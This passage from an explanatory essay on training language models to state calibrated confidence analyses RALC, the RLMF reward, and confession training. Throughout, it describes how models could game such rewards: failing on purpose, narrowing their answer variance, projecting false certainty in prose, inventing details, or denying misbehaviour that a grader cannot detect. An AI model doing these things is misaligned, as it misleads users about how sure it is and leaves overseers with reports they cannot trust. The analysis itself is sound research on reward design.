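Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on five open models and three sets of questions. They measured a version of expected calibration error (ECE) based on how confident the rewritten answers sounded. When confidence was estimated from repeated sampling, this error fell by 45% to 59% with the curve from the same set of questions, and by 30% to 62% with the curve from a different set. RALC also conveyed the intended confidence more reliably than a version that gave the rewriting model the corrected confidence but no list of hedges.

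The same panel of models rated the hedges and judged the rewritten answers, so these results partly measure the panel's consistency with itself. The researchers checked the panel against human ratings of similar phrases, but no human readers used the rewritten answers to form beliefs or make decisions.

The correction also can't add information. It adjusts every confidence using the same curve, so if the original confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the corrected confidence won't either. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the original estimate limits the method.

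They also propose a measure of how surprised readers would be to learn the truth. It multiplies the change in the readers' belief by how closely they agreed beforehand, so a wrong answer scores worst when everyone thought it sounded certain. The measure is for comparing answers, and it would make a poor training reward because it isn't a proper score. When readers agree almost perfectly, its expected value is lowest if the wording conveys the square root of the true odds, so a model with a credence of 0.9 would score best by sounding only 75% sure. The measure also falls towards zero as readers' agreement disappears, so training on it would reward wording that nobody can interpret.

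### Rewarding agreement with the model's own answers

Liu and colleagues instead train the number itself, mainly to match the model's own consistency, with a method called reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF). Suppose a one-sentence answer has a stated confidence of q, and the model's samples agree with it a fraction g of the time. Apart from some terms for correct formatting, the reward is

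12 × [1 − (q − g)²] + [1 − (q − 1[right])²] + 1[right]

The last two terms are RLCR's reward plus a constant, so RLMF combines a report score with a much larger reward for sincerity, which it measures by repeated sampling.

A model maximizes this reward by stating a weighted average, with a weight of 12 on the agreement between its samples and 1 on the chance that its answer is right. Suppose a model gives the same departure time in 90% of its samples, but such answers are right only 70% of the time. It maximizes the reward by stating (12 × 0.9 + 0.7)/13, or about 88%. A traveller who should stay for dinner only if the time is at least 75% likely to be right would then stay when they should leave.

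The bonus for accurately predicting this match can nearly double how strongly training reinforces a reply's numbers. Liu and colleagues limit it to replies with better-than-average numbers because otherwise the model could earn it by stating mismatched numbers and correctly predicting the mismatch.

The models were trained on questions about obscure people and works, then tested on ten question sets. The table shows average faithfulness, measured by the range-limited version of cMFG. The untrained models expressed their confidence in words, and the trained ones gave numbers except in the last column.

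| Model | Untrained | Same reward without the predictions | RLMF | RLMF, after rewriting in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 when prompted to hedge according to their confidence. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for the Llama model and from 55% to 57% for the Qwen model.

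A model that always states the same number can also score well on this version, but unlike the RLMF models, it could not be about equally faithful at every level of confidence.

In early experiments with the Llama model, removing the small correctness reward lowered accuracy from 39% to 27%. This fits the earlier finding that a Brier score without a correctness reward gives a model an incentive to fail on purpose. Raising the weight on consistency from 12 to 25 made the model less faithful, and its faithfulness score fell from 0.65 to 0.57. The formula for the best number doesn't predict this drop, so the cause is probably how the training proceeded.

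The reward gives the model little incentive to lower its confidence in an answer it always repeats. A confident mistake can earn almost the full reward for consistency, and only the two smaller terms penalize it. The model could also make its numbers easier to get right by varying its answers less, because the samples that measure consistency come from the model being trained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between matching a model's own confidence and matching the facts, and say the right balance depends on the application.

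### Rewarding honesty in a separate report

The two rewards in the weighted sum can conflict because both depend on the same number. The conflict disappears if the model produces two outputs and each reward depends on only one of them. For example, the model could write an answer to please its reader and separately report its credence as a number that only the scoring rule uses. Its best report would then be its true credence, however much weight the developer put on pleasing the reader.

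OpenAI's confession training, which Joglekar and colleagues developed in 2025, applies this idea to misbehaviour. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it, the model first gives its main answer and then writes a confession about it. The reward for the confession depends on its honesty and is separate from the reward for the task, so a model that admits to cutting corners keeps its task reward. The trained models' confessions rarely missed misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but the models were reporting what they had done, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained this way would state probabilities.

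Rewarding the confession separately doesn't remove the incentives created by the main answer's reward. A prosecutor trained on the juror's belief would still gain by inventing a witness, and would then be rewarded again for admitting it in the confession. A developer who reads the confession learns that the witness was invented, but a juror who sees only the argument doesn't. If the juror reads the confession before deciding, an honest confession makes a conviction less likely, so the two rewards conflict again unless the developer measures the juror's belief before showing the confession.

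The honesty reward also needs a grader that can determine what the model did. If the grader can't detect a kind of misbehaviour, the model can earn the reward by denying it.

Another concern is that both kinds of training change the same network. *Split Personality Training* points out that training for honest confessions could in theory make the model worse at its main task. Its design puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off while the main model writes its answer, so training the reporter can neither improve nor worsen that answer.

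### Unscored prose around a scored number

Separating the outputs solves the problem for the number, but readers also respond to the text around it. Suppose a chatbot with a credence of 0.7 tells the halfway listener "70%", which leaves them at 0.6. If the chatbot can raise that belief to 0.7 with a firmer tone or a longer explanation, it has no reason under the weighted sum to exaggerate the number. Stating 70% gets the best possible report score, and the surrounding text gets the best possible listener-accuracy score. This is true for any w between 0 and 1, so the chatbot exaggerates in the text instead of in the number.

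Whether that is a problem depends on what the prose contains. A link to the timetable and an invented memory of catching the train could each raise the listener's belief by 0.1, and both would then earn the same reward. If an influence reward replaced the listener-accuracy reward, the text would keep pushing the listener towards certainty while the stated probabilities stayed perfectly calibrated, so checking only those probabilities would not reveal the problem.

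RALC controls part of the prose, because it replaces the hedges and its panel judges how confident the whole answer sounds. But the rewriting model is supposed to preserve the content, so a false detail in the original answer is likely to survive. RLMF attaches a number to every sentence, including those that support the main answer, but its largest reward is for matching the model's consistency, so a detail the model invents every time can get a high number. Its correctness reward depends only on whether the reply contains the right answer.

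Fact-checking each sentence, as Zhang and colleagues do in LoVeC, addresses false details more directly. Band and colleagues' forecast reward scores all the prose, but it again depends on the listener, who can misread it.

A developer could also hide the stated probability from a panel of readers, ask them how confident the rest of the reply sounds, and penalise any difference between their answer and the stated probability. This would discourage a reply that states 70% in a tone of certainty, but it would not catch an invented timetable presented in a suitably doubtful tone.
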